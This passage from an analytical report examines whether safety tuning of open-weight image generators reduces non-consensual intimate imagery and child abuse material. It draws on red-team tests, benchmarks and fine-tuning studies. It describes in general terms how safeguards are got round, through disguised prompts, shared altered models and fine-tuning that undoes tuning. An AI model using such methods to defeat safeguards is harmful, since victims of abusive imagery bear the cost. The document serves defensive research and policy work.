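The history of NCII also supports the friction argument. NTIA points out that before generative AI, making a realistic fake nude took considerable skill with photo-editing software and a good deal of time. Open generators made it quick and easy. Anyone who believes this added much harm to a world that already had Photoshop can't consistently dismiss the obstacles that tuning creates. Those obstacles are smaller, though, since learning to retouch photographs convincingly takes months, while finding and installing an altered model may take an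 evening.

A more recent case shows what can happen when an obstacle disappears. Grok, the AI tool from Elon Musk's company xAI, introduced one-click image editing on the social network X. In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimates from a sample that users made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. Other tools for making such images, including the open models, had existed for years, but most of these users probably would not otherwise have installed one.

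Grok is a hosted service, so this case doesn't directly test tuning an open-weight model. X also gave its users an audience and a trend to follow, and nobody knows how many of the images would have appeared without the new button. The estimate is good evidence that convenience brings in many people, but it doesn't measure how many would leave if a model refused them.

### Ageing models

Another reply to the substitution argument is that old models fall behind newer ones. A misuser limited to a 2022 model gets pictures of 2022 quality, and this disadvantage grows each year as the gap between n and u widens.

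The loss can't grow beyond c, because it is the smaller of n − u and c. Once the old models fall far enough behind, the misuser switches to an altered new one, and from then on only the difficulty of getting it matters. As soon as somebody shares a good altered copy, that copy becomes the best untuned model in circulation, so u rises nearly to n.

Old models may also lose less of their usefulness for abuse than general quality rankings suggest. By 2024, NTIA was already describing AI CSAM that people could easily confuse with photographs, and further realism adds little to a picture that is already convincing. People have also spent years making LoRAs for old base models. The argument that untuned models will become outdated is stronger when it rests on convenience. Tuning that stops a new editing model from making a fake nude out of one photograph denies people an easier method, at least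 until an altered copy appears.

### People who use the defaults

The substitution argument does not apply to ordinary users. Someone who asks for a beach scene and gets a clothed family instead of a nude one has no reason to look for an untuned model, so tuning still protects them from images they didn't ask for.

Williams and colleagues argue that AI accidents, such as harmful health advice, increase with the number of people exposed, so a company that drops its safeguards adds to the total even if a rival has already dropped its own. As an invented example, suppose a million people each make 100 innocent pictures, and one picture in 10,000 contains unwanted nudity. That is 10,000 accidents, and tuning that cuts the rate by 90% prevents 9,000 of them. The calculation doesn't need to account for people switching to untuned models, so the availability of those models doesn't change the result.

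An unwanted nude of an imaginary person does much less harm than a fake nude of a real one, so the two kinds of prevented image should be counted separately.

### One altered copy can serve everyone

A serious weakness of the friction argument is that only one person has to overcome the obstacle. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and conclude that defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". But whoever does that work can give the altered model away. If undoing the tuning takes 100 hours and 10,000 people use the result, the work comes to 36 seconds per user.

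Tse and colleagues sort those who threaten an open model into four tiers: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers who can train LoRAs, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. They argue that the links between the tiers matter more than any single tier, because a capable team can remove the safeguards and re-release the model for ordinary users to download and run.

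The chance that nobody shares an altered copy is also small. Suppose ten people are able and inclined to alter a new model and publish it, and the tuning gives each an 80% chance of giving up, independently of the others. The chance that all ten give up is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one publishes an altered copy is about 89%.

Sharing a model doesn't reduce c to zero, because people still have to find the file and run it. GitHub, which has an interest in the matter because it hosts software, told the US government that even for material anyone can reach online, "the default state is obscurity" (quoted in NTIA's *Background* chapter). How widely a model spreads depends largely on the platforms that list and promote it.

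Tuning can help those platforms indirectly. If a popular base model readily made NCII as released, a hub could remove the abusive tool only by removing a model that everyone else uses for drawing. Once the developer has tuned the base model, the version that makes NCII is often a separate file, which a hub can delete without inconveniencing other users. Kapoor and colleagues judge that stopping the spread of general-purpose image generators is generally not feasible, since many run on a phone or laptop, but that cracking down on models tailored for NCII is feasible and warranted. How much this helps depends on whether other hubs delete the file too.

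### Counting people and counting images

These arguments apply to different people, so any estimate of what tuning prevents has to add up the groups separately. A simple model of total misuse, M, is

M = Σ N × m × (1 − s)

where the sum runs over groups of misusers and

- N is the number of people in the group;
- m is the number of abusive images each would make if the new model were untuned;
- s is the share of those images that tuning prevents after substitution, that is, once people have had the chance to switch tools.

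If tuning initially blocks a share b of the group's images, and people make a share w of the blocked images with another tool instead, then the last quantity is s = b(1 − w). Even if tuning blocks every image (b = 1), s is 0 when people make all of them with another tool (w = 1).

The numbers in this example are invented. Tuning initially blocks 90% of the opportunists' images, but they make one in nine of the blocked images elsewhere, so s = 0.9 × 8/9 = 80%. For simplicity, the example assumes that 80% of the opportunists stop completely and the rest carry on as before. Tuning stops none of the determined misusers, whether they download altered models or alter models themselves.

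| Group | People | Images each | Images without tuning | Share prevented | Images with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | 900 | 2 | 1,800 | 80% | 360 |
| Downloaders of altered models | 90 | 50 | 4,500 | 0% | 4,500 |
| Makers of altered models | 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 0% | 5,000 |
| All | 1,000 | | 11,300 | 13% | 9,860 |

Tuning stops 72% of the people (720 of the 1,000) but prevents only 13% of the images (1,440 of the 11,300). Both percentages are correct, so a developer could truthfully publish 72% while a critic publishes 13%.

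Neither measure is obviously the right one for harm. Ten makers with 500 images each may be producing variations on a few victims, while 720 schoolboys may each have a different classmate in mind. If each opportunist targets one person, each downloader three and each maker ten, with no overlap, there are 1,270 victims, and tuning spares 720 of them, or 57%. For AI CSAM of imaginary children, the number of images is more informative, because a count of victims would miss most of the problem.

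The results are also sensitive to the inputs. If opportunists made ten images each instead of two, the same tuning would prevent 39% of all images. Some opportunists who switch may also find a much more permissive tool and use it more. If 30 people, about 3% of the opportunists, went from two images to 50, the extra 48 images each would cancel the entire reduction of 1,440.

To replace the invented numbers, researchers need to know how many people are in each group, how many images each person makes, and what share of people switch to another tool after being refused. Request logs and download counts can help with the first two, although a download count doesn't show how many images people went on to make. The share who switch is the hardest to observe, because an app can record a refusal but not what the person did next.

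## Tests of models used as released

In the formula for total misuse, b is the share of abusive images that tuning blocks before anyone switches tools. It is the easiest quantity to measure, because a tester can send the same prompts to several unaltered models and count the harmful images.

### The Cinder evaluation

The main evidence on a safety-tuned open model comes from its developer. In February 2026, Black Forest Labs published the results of attacks on its five FLUX.2 models, which the outside firm Cinder carried out before their release. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts to try to make the models generate NCII and CSAM. Some prompts asked for an abusive image directly, while others disguised the request or combined features that are harmless separately. For models that accept pictures, Cinder also supplied photographs and asked for abusive alterations.

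Human labellers judged the results. For NCII, they considered whether the picture showed someone undressed and whether that person was still identifiable. For CSAM, they considered apparent age, nudity and other sexual or abusive features. They also noted why attacks failed, for example because the model did not follow the prompt or cropped the picture.

Cinder ran the same test on leading open models from other companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many "vulnerabilities" as these rivals, and 77–98% fewer than their earlier checkpoints. The small [klein] models, which Black Forest Labs expects people to run at home the most, had the fewest.

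The comparison with earlier checkpoints is better evidence of tuning's effect. Two companies' models differ in their training data, their architecture and how closely they follow a prompt, so a gap between them may have little to do with safety work. Checkpoints of one model share most of these things, although Black Forest Labs also distilled some of the models between checkpoints (trained them to work with fewer parameters and steps), which may account for part of the change. The reductions range widely, from 77%, which leaves 23 of every 100 successful attacks, to 98%, which leaves 2.

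Black Forest Labs commissioned the test and decided what to publish. It also used Cinder's findings during development to improve the tuning, an advantage the rival models didn't have. The final FLUX.2 models may therefore have faced attacks similar to those they had already been tuned against, and different attacks might succeed more often.

The company states that the evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", for example with a LoRA. The company expects the tuning to be hard to undo, but this is therefore only a prediction. The measured results apply to use of the models as released.

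### What "ten times fewer" leaves unsaid

Black Forest Labs reports each model's attack success rate only as a fraction of the highest, HunyuanImage 3.0's. A rate ten times lower could therefore mean that 5% of attacks succeed instead of 50%, or 0.5% instead of 5%.

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability, and a home computer makes a picture in nine seconds.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of success | Time |
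|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 45 seconds |
| 5% | 59 | 9 minutes |
| 0.5% | 598 | 90 minutes |

A tenfold improvement delays the attacker by about eight minutes in the first case and about 80 in the second. That might deter a casual user, but it wouldn't stop someone willing to leave a computer running overnight.

The assumption of independence may overstate how much the safeguard protects. An average success rate of 5% could mean that each prompt works on one attempt in twenty, or that 5% of prompts work every time. In the second case, once someone finds a working prompt, they can share it so that others don't have to search.

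The combined figure also mixes NCII with CSAM, and text prompts with uploaded photographs. A model could have a good average because it resists text prompts well, even if it does badly with photographs. Only the rate for uploaded photographs matters to someone worried about what a stranger might do with their photograph.

Even with these gaps, Black Forest Labs has published more than many companies do. Ana-Maria Creţu, who led the data-filtering study described earlier, complains in an article by CISPA, a German security research centre, that companies publicly support child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they have adopted or how well they work. Outsiders can't easily check for themselves, because making CSAM is illegal even for research, so they test with adult pornography, violence or harmless stand-ins.

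### Independent tests

Two years ago, open models had little default safety. Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, tested ten Stable Diffusion models, the five most downloaded from Hugging Face and the five most downloaded from Civitai. They ran 40 sexual and violent prompts 20 times on each model and checked the 8,000 pictures with a commercial classifier. On average, 35.5% of the pictures were safe. Stable Diffusion 3, the newest model, had the highest share, 55%, and the worst community checkpoint had the lowest, 18%. None of the models refused a prompt. The researchers also made 16,000 pictures of public figures, but considered most of them too unrealistic or unrecognisable to be useful for abuse.

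That last finding is now out of date. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) used a language model to rewrite ordinary news captions as harmful prompts, then sent them to five open models with the external safety filters off. Eight people labelled 1,500 of the pictures. Among the harmful pictures from FLUX.1 [dev], the predecessor of the FLUX.2 models that Cinder tested, 31% looked clearly realistic.

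Sexual prompts produced sexual pictures 66% of the time with FLUX.1 [dev], 36% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 32% with SDXL. The rates for two community checkpoints advertised as able to make such pictures were 50% and 54%. Each figure comes from only 50 pictures, so the difference between FLUX.1 [dev] and the community checkpoints could be due to chance, but the difference between FLUX.1 [dev] and the other two models is probably real. A model can therefore be as likely to make sexual images as released as one that hobbyists have altered for the purpose.

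Giakoumoglou and colleagues also ran three widely used moderation tools on the pictures. The tools were usually right when they flagged a picture, but they missed many harmful ones. This is reason for caution about Black Forest Labs' statement that standard moderation can almost eliminate the attacks its tuning misses. However, the tools did particularly badly on stereotypes and hate, which Cinder's test did not include.

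The best independent figures for FLUX.2 come from *InGuard* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, a competitor of FLUX.2's developer. The team tested five current open models, including the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [klein] Base. They had a vision model describe real images from the internet, used the descriptions as prompts, and had another model label the resulting images. People checked about 1,000 of the labels and found more than 98% correct. The team also tried five older sets of sexual prompts. The table compares FLUX.2 [klein] with Tencent's HunyuanImage 2.1, which is related to the model that did worst in Cinder's test.

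| Source of the sexual prompts | FLUX.2 [klein] 9B Base | HunyuanImage 2.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of real images (RevGen) | 30.5% | 76.9% | 2.5 |
| Prompts optimised to attack older models (Ring-A-Bell) | 52.8% | 60.3% | 1.1 |
| Prompts selected because they reliably work (Six-CD) | 11.2% | 55.3% | 5.0 |
| Prompts collected online (I2P) | 3.2% | 12.8% | 4.0 |
| Prompts collected online (T2ISafety) | 3.0% | 19.2% | 6.5 |
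| Prompts optimised to attack older models (MMA-Diffusion) | 1.2% | 25.5% | 21 |

FLUX.2 [klein] had the lowest rate of the five models on every set except Ring-A-Bell. The researchers who ran the tests work for Alibaba, which makes two of the other models, Qwen-Image and Z-Image, so they had no reason to favor FLUX. This is good evidence that FLUX.2 is safer by default than its rivals.

But the size of the advantage depends on the prompts. With the same two models, it ranges from almost nothing to a factor of 21. The absolute rate for FLUX.2 [klein] varies even more, from 1% to 53%. The "ten times fewer" result is therefore specific to Cinder's attacks.

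*InGuard* counted explicit pictures of any kind, including legal ones of imaginary adults, while Cinder counted NCII and CSAM, so a model can do well against one standard and badly against the other. Violence is the clearest example. Prompts for gore worked on FLUX.2 [klein] 89% of the time, about as often as on most of its rivals, so people who download the model get little protection from it. Black Forest Labs filters violence on its own hosted services, but its published account of the tuning covers only NCII and CSAM.

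Open models have not generally become safer over time. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), a preprint partly from the German research centre DFKI, tested 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026 on the same 10,000 prompts. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points per year of release. Pictures of hate and self-harm increased the most, while nudity stayed flat.

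The researchers suggest that better models follow harmful prompts more faithfully and make more realistic pictures, which raises the measured rate even if developers do as much safety work as before. They also suggest that developers filter sexual images more carefully than other kinds. If so, the flat rate for nudity may be progress, because without that filtering it would have risen too.

### Harmful pictures from innocent prompts

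All these tests mostly use prompts that ask for something harmful. Ordinary users don't, and the risk to them is much smaller.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues used the original news captions as a control. Of 250 pictures, two had sexual content, one was violent and eight contained stereotypes. In *InGuard*, 7,600 non-pornographic prompts, some of them gory, produced pornography 0.12% to 0.53% of the time, depending on the model. Prompts without gore produced visible blood or other gore up to 3.2% of the time. Many of the harmless prompts were deliberately borderline, so everyday requests may produce such images even less often.

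FLUX.2 [klein] produced pornography from 0.14% of the non-pornographic prompts, about the same as Qwen-Image and Z-Image, despite its large advantage on sexual prompts. At that rate, an app that makes millions of pictures from non-pornographic prompts would still produce thousands of pornographic ones. But these figures are no evidence that a developer's extra tuning reduces such accidents much below the level of other current models.

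*No Safe Dose* supports the same conclusion. Friedrich and colleagues trained versions of one model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. On 1,000 harmless prompts, every version had an unsafe rate of around 1%, which the researchers attributed to classifier errors. On 9,000 harmful prompts, the rate ranged from 18% to 29%.

*ART* (2024) used an automated search to find safe-looking prompts that produce unsafe pictures. The prompts it found did so much more often, about 59–78% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. Because the search targeted these failures, the result shows that they exist but is weak evidence of how often a person would run into one.

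The overall rate of images flagged as unsafe in any test depends on the mix of prompts. For the version that Friedrich and colleagues trained without unsafe images, the rate was 1.2% on harmless prompts and 18.3% on harmful ones. Since 90% of their prompts were harmful, the overall rate was 16.6%. If only 1% of an app's users asked for something harmful, about 1.4% of the same model's images would be flagged, most of them because of classifier errors.

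Tuning therefore mostly changes how a model responds to people who ask for harmful pictures. This helps deployers whose users include such people, and it may stop some opportunistic misusers. People who type only harmless prompts benefit less than the headline reductions suggest.

### How much filtering the training data helps

Friedrich and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate the effect of unsafe training images. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch several times and changed only the data. (Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which also provided computing for the study.)

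| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe pictures, all prompts | Unsafe pictures, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% (the data as collected) | 20.6% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% |

A small share of unsafe images in the training data accounts for much of a model's unsafe output, and each further increase adds less. The share also matters more than the number. Researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of 8 million, where they made up 1.2% of the data, and into one of 1 million, where they made up 9.6%. The model trained on the larger set produced unsafe pictures 20.6% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the smaller set. A developer who doubles the size of a dataset therefore can't rely on the extra safe images alone, but doesn't need a stricter filter either.

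Friedrich and colleagues report that filtering cut the risk from harmful prompts by about 35%, from 28.2% to 18.3%. The higher figure comes from the 5% dataset, which the team made by adding duplicates of unsafe images. Compared with the data as collected, filtering cut the rate by about a fifth, from 22.8% to 18.3%. The reduction was larger for sexual images. In the category breakdown in the preprint's first version, nudity and sexual content together fell by a third, from 7.7% of all pictures to 5.1%.

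The model still made unsafe pictures even though its training images had been filtered to remove unsafe ones, so the team first checked whether the filter had missed some. Removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged lowered the rate of unsafe pictures only to 13.6%. The team then replaced the synthetic training images with filtered photographs and other images from the web, and the rate rose to 23.1%. Replacing the part of the model that processes the prompt with SafeCLIP, a safety-tuned alternative, lowered the rate to 9.6%. The model most likely produces the remaining unsafe pictures by combining harmless things it has learned.

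Creţu and colleagues, who used paid raters to judge their pictures of children wearing glasses, ran into the same problem. With children filtered out of the training data, someone using ordinary prompts needed 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success on one dataset and 9 on another. These figures imply that each attempt succeeded about 22–24% of the time on the first and 28–31% on the second. An automated search for better prompts cut the attempts needed to 9 and 7.

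Filtering raised the average apparent age of children in the generated pictures from 7 or 8 to about 15. That may matter to an offender looking for younger children, but a 15-year-old is still legally a child. The filter also removed 27% of the training images and, in one of the two datasets, wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives closed models "limited protection" and open models none, since fine-tuning can undo it. An open model that nobody has altered has the same limited protection as a closed one.

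Neither study tested the tuning that companies apply after training, which seems to reduce harmful output more than filtering does. Black Forest Labs reports that tuning reduced it by 77–98%, while filtering reduced it by a fifth to a third in *No Safe Dose*. The comparison is rough because the prompts and definitions of harm differed, but the gap is large.

### What safety costs in quality

Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering had no measurable effect on picture quality. Studies of tuning often report the same, but the usual measures may be too crude to detect the damage. One, FID, compares the overall statistics of a batch of generated pictures with those of real ones, and another, CLIPScore, gives a single number for how well a picture matches its prompt. Both scores can be good even when a picture shows two vases and the user asked for three.

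In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test, TIFA, to eight existing safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. TIFA turns each prompt into questions about objects, colours, numbers and positions, and another model answers them by looking at the picture. All eight methods made the model worse at following prompts, by 2% to 21%. On GenEval, a second test of the same kind, the losses were 4% to 40%.

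| Method | Attacks that produced nudity | Loss on TIFA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | |
| RECE | 18.1% | 2.0% |
| DES | 1.0% | 6.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 17.3% |
| SafeCLIP | 38.1% | 21.2% |
| Yousaf and colleagues' own | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The usual measures can be misleading. For example, DES slightly improved the model's FID, but accuracy on questions about food fell from 84% to 71%.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to the text encoder, which turns prompts into vectors of length 1. They measure how far apart the vectors of harmless prompts are with

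S = (1/B) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

where B is the number of prompts, zᵢ is the vector for one of them and z̄ is the average of all the vectors. For two prompts, S works out as (1 − s)/2, where s is their similarity (1 if they are identical). If tuning raises the similarity of "two vases" and "three vases" from 0.6 to 0.7 (invented numbers), S falls from 0.2 to 0.15, and the image generator has less to tell them apart by. DES shrank the spread to 80% of its original value and AdvUnlearn to 72%, which fits their losses on TIFA. When the team added a penalty for shrinkage to DES, its TIFA score recovered from 71.6 to 74.5, close to the original model's 76.3.

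In *No Safe Dose*, SafeCLIP greatly lowered the unsafe rate and had almost no effect on the usual quality measures. However, Yousaf and colleagues found that it damaged prompt-following more than any other method they tested. Friedrich and colleagues trained their generator with SafeCLIP from the start, so the generator could adapt to it. The damage may therefore be smaller in their case, but FID and CLIPScore can't show whether it is.

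A loss of quality matters for safety because people can choose another model. Yousaf and colleagues warn that tuned models may become "less attractive than their unrestricted counterparts". An illustrator who asks for three vases and keeps getting two has an innocent reason to switch to an untuned checkpoint, which lacks the safer defaults.

As an invented example, suppose tuning cuts accidental nudity by 90%, but a share q of users move to an untuned version that produces k times as much of it as the original model. Compared with no tuning, the average accident rate is

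0.1(1 − q) + kq

If 10% of users leave for a version like the original (k = 1), the overall accident rate is 0.19 times the original model's, so the benefit shrinks from 90% to 81%. If they leave for a checkpoint trained on pornography, with ten times the original's accident rate (k = 10), the overall rate is 1.09 times the original's, slightly worse than if the developer had never tuned the model. When more people use untuned checkpoints, more people also improve and share them, which helps determined misusers.

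No one knows how many people switch for this reason, and the evidence on quality comes mainly from a 2022 model and academic methods. A large loss of quality is also not inevitable, since Yousaf and colleagues' own method lost only 1.2%. Black Forest Labs says that FLUX.2 still ranks among the most capable and popular open models, which suggests that its tuning hasn't driven many people away. But that ranking doesn't measure how much better FLUX.2 would have followed prompts without the tuning. The company could find out by running a test like TIFA on the checkpoints from before and after tuning.

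## Tests of models fine-tuned after release

Most people fine-tune an image generator to teach it a certain style or what a product looks like. This training often unintentionally weakens the model's safeguards.

### Safeguards lost by accident

*Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of this problem. The team safety-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and a related method, SDD, then trained the resulting models on three sets of anime-style pictures: Pokémon, images from the manga *Naruto*, and drawings from a fan-art website. They chose the fan-art drawings because these were close to the border between safe and unsafe. They also checked that none of the pictures in the three sets openly showed exposed body parts.

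They then gave the models explicit and suggestive prompts and counted the pictures that showed exposed body parts. In the "full" rows below, both the safety tuning and the later training could change all the weights. In the "LoRA" rows, both were done with small add-ons.

| Model | Before further training | After Pokémon | After *Naruto* | After borderline drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
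| ESD, full | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| ESD, LoRA | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| SDD, full | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |

Further training made every safety-tuned model less safe, and the borderline drawings had the largest effect. But each model remained safer than one without safety tuning that had the same further training. Full ESD tuning initially cut the rate of unsafe images by 80%. After both models were trained on Pokémon images, the rate was still 62% lower with ESD than without it. After training on the borderline drawings, it was 24% lower.

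Kim and colleagues were especially concerned about users who do not know that their safeguards have weakened. A hobbyist who trains a model to draw Pokémon has no reason to check whether it also draws nudes. Companies that fine-tune models for customers face the same problem, and screening the customers' training pictures doesn't solve it because the pictures are harmless.

These percentages come from prompts that invite nudity, so the hobbyist is likely to see lower rates. The risk is larger for a deployer who puts the new checkpoint into an app, assumes it is as safe as the base model, and has some users who will try to misuse it.

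### Human ratings of 50 prompts

He and colleagues used UCE to remove unsafe concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on 1,220 pictures in the style of *Naruto*. Each version of the model made one picture for each of 50 unsafe prompts. The model's safety checker was on and replaced some pictures with black squares. People judged the pictures, because automated detectors often miss harmful ones.

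| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| After editing | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| After editing and LoRA training | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| After editing and full fine-tuning | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| After editing and DoRA training (a variant of LoRA) | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The number of unsafe pictures fell from 10 to 2 with the edit and rose to 11 after LoRA training, a complete reversal if the black squares are ignored. If each black square hides an unsafe picture, the original model made 18, the edited model 9 and the LoRA-trained one 15. On that count, LoRA training undid much of the edit, but full fine-tuning undid none of it (8) and DoRA training made the model safer than the edit alone had (5). The checker also blocks some harmless pictures, so the true figures probably lie between the two counts.

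With only 50 prompts, chance could explain many of these differences, such as a rise from 9 to 15, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 2 to 11.

The results for FLUX.1 [schnell], a fast version of the first FLUX model, included no black squares. The original model made 11 unsafe pictures, the edited model made 3, and the edited model made 7 after fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned without the edit made 9, so the edited model made eight fewer unsafe pictures than the unedited one before fine-tuning and two fewer after. The rise from 3 to 7 could again be chance. The study is good evidence that an edit can fail after unrelated training, but weak evidence of how often or how badly this happens.

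### The SPQR benchmark

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, ran a larger comparison, which they have since revised and extended. They put 11 safety methods, including ESD and UCE, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and scored each on four dimensions:

- **Safety (S)** is 1 − h/100, where h is the harmfulness score that two automated detectors give the model's pictures from harmful prompts.
- **Prompt adherence (P)** is based on CLIPScore for harmless prompts.
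- **Quality (Q)** is based on FID, rescaled so that higher is better.
- **Robustness (R)** is 1/(1 + e^Δ), where Δ is the change in h after harmless fine-tuning.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four scores, 4/(1/S + 1/P + 1/Q + 1/R), so one very low score keeps it low even when the other three are high.

The benchmark has three fine-tuning profiles. "Lite" trains a LoRA, "Moderate" changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, and "Standard" changes the whole denoising network. The comparison below uses captioned photographs of everyday scenes as training data.

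| Method | Safety before fine-tuning | Robustness, Standard | Robustness, Moderate | Robustness, Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 |
| SalUn | 0.998 | 0.726 | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| ESD | 0.936 | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 |
| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.383 | 0.549 | 0.923 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.894 | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 |
| FMN | 0.884 | 0.149 | 0.113 | 0.146 |

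A model's safety at release is a poor guide to how well that safety lasts. STEREO had one of the highest safety scores but one of the lower robustness scores under the Standard profile. AdvUnlearn let through only 0.4% of attacks in Yousaf and colleagues' test of released models, but it was one of the two least robust methods here. UCE held up well under fine-tuning, although Lu and colleagues found it easy to get around with unusual inputs. Developers therefore need to test resistance to clever prompts separately from resistance to further training.

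The robustness scores are more useful for ranking methods than for estimating how much safety a model lost, because they are hard to convert into numbers of harmful pictures. By the formula, a model that doesn't change scores 0.5, not 1. If h is a percentage, as the safety formula implies, FMN's 0.149 would mean that harmfulness rose by only 1.7 percentage points, which hardly fits the team's description of a "severe robustness collapse". SalUn's safety score of 0.998 would mean that h was 0.2 and could fall by at most 0.2. Its robustness could then be at most 0.55, but the benchmark gives it 0.726 to 1.000. The team may have used different prompts or scales for the two dimensions.

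Robustness also varied widely with the choice of harmless training data. Under the Standard profile, ESD scored 0.684 with the everyday photographs, 0.697 with medical images and 0.227 with Arabic captions. RECE, the most robust method overall, fell from 0.980 to 0.605 with Arabic captions. A developer who tests only with English captions could therefore miss a weakness that affects deployers in other countries.

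Alam and colleagues call the loss of safety silent because the pictures otherwise get better. FID, a measure of picture quality, improved for all 11 methods after full fine-tuning. A deployer who checks only picture quality would conclude that the training had gone well.

For three methods, the team repeated the original safety tuning after fine-tuning. This recovered 86% of the original safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for FMN. A deployer can repeat the tuning only if the developer has published the method, and would still have to test the result.

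### Is a LoRA safer than full fine-tuning?

LoRAs are the most common kind of customisation, so their effect matters most in practice. In SPQR, most safety methods were more robust to a LoRA than to full fine-tuning. Lower-rank LoRAs also weakened the safety tuning less. With UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.5, robustness was 0.923 at rank 4, 0.819 at rank 8 and 0.671 at rank 16, and the larger SDXL showed the same pattern. A higher rank allows a LoRA to change the model in more ways, including ways that interfere with its safety tuning.

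Kim and colleagues seem to disagree, since LoRAs did a great deal of damage in their tests, but the safety tuning in those tests was also a LoRA. They also tested the more realistic combination, in which the developer changes all the weights and a hobbyist adds a LoRA. One measure of unsafe pictures barely changed (from 9.2% to 8.9%), while another, based on exposed body parts, rose slightly (from 1.8% to 2.3%).

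In He and colleagues' study, LoRA training damaged the UCE safety edit more than full fine-tuning did. Their LoRA changed only the text encoder. UCE redirects particular embeddings, so the edit may no longer work if the encoder starts to produce different ones for the same words. The other studies don't show that LoRAs are generally harmless either, since AdvUnlearn and FMN did badly under all three of SPQR's profiles.

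### Why harmless training weakens safeguards

Lu and colleagues showed that safety tuning often redirects a concept without removing the model's ability to draw it. Further training can then undo the safety tuning by disturbing the redirection, without teaching the model anything harmful.

Kim and colleagues found evidence that fine-tuning does this quite directly. As they trained a safety-tuned model on Pokémon, unsafe pictures increased quickly at first, before the model had picked up the anime style. The team then took the add-on that this training had produced and subtracted it from the original model. The original now made less nudity, so the add-on must have contained something like the reverse of the safety tuning. As a simplification, the weights after fine-tuning are

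W₀ + (1 − k)ΔW_safe + ΔW_style

where W₀ is the original model, ΔW_safe is the change that safety tuning made, ΔW_style is the new style, and k is the share of the safety tuning that the training cancels. If k is 0.4 (an invented figure), 60% of the safety change remains.

Training on harmless pictures can cancel safety tuning because the tuning usually makes a model slightly worse at ordinary pictures too. The original developer had already adjusted W₀ to fit a vast number of pictures, so moving the weights back towards W₀ often reduces the error on new ones. The improvement in FID after fine-tuning fits this explanation. The effect also seems to depend on how similar the pictures are to the erased concept. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the borderline drawings did the most damage and were the most similar to nudity. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, by Hsiung, Pang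 and colleagues, studies a related similarity in language models, between the data for safety training and the data for later fine-tuning.

Suppressed abilities other than generating nudity can return in the same way. Before fine-tuning, FLUX.1 [dev] added an artist's signature to 3% of pictures when prompts asked for one. After 2,000 steps of LoRA training on Pokémon pictures, none of which had a signature, it added one to 25%. Kim and colleagues also saw more nudity from FLUX.1 after similar training, but reported examples instead of a rate.

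### Defences that should survive fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues' remedy, Modular LoRA, keeps the safety tuning in a separate add-on. The user detaches it, uses the original model to train a style add-on, and then attaches both. Because the safety add-on is absent during training, the style add-on can't learn to cancel it. With ESD, the share of pictures with exposed body parts rose from 4.5% to an average of 6.1%, compared with 17.1% after ordinary LoRA training. Modular LoRA did less well on a broader set of harmful prompts, where the share of inappropriate pictures rose from 41.4% to 48.7%.

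This could work well for a company that fine-tunes models on its own servers. It is poorly suited to open releases, because the developer would have to publish the untuned model and trust everyone to reattach the safety add-on. Kim and colleagues call it an "intermediate solution".

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, try to make the safeguard last without the user's help. They suspect that ordinary safety tuning finds weights that are safe themselves but have unsafe weights close by, so a small push in almost any direction can undo it. Their method, ResAlign, simulates later fine-tuning while it tunes the model and penalises any harm that returns. It minimises

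H(θ) + αU(θ) + β[H(θ*) − H(θ)]

- θ is the model's weights, and θ* is what they become after simulated fine-tuning.
- H is higher when the model is better at reproducing harmful pictures.
- U measures how far the model has moved from the original on harmless prompts.
- α and β set the importance of the second and third terms.

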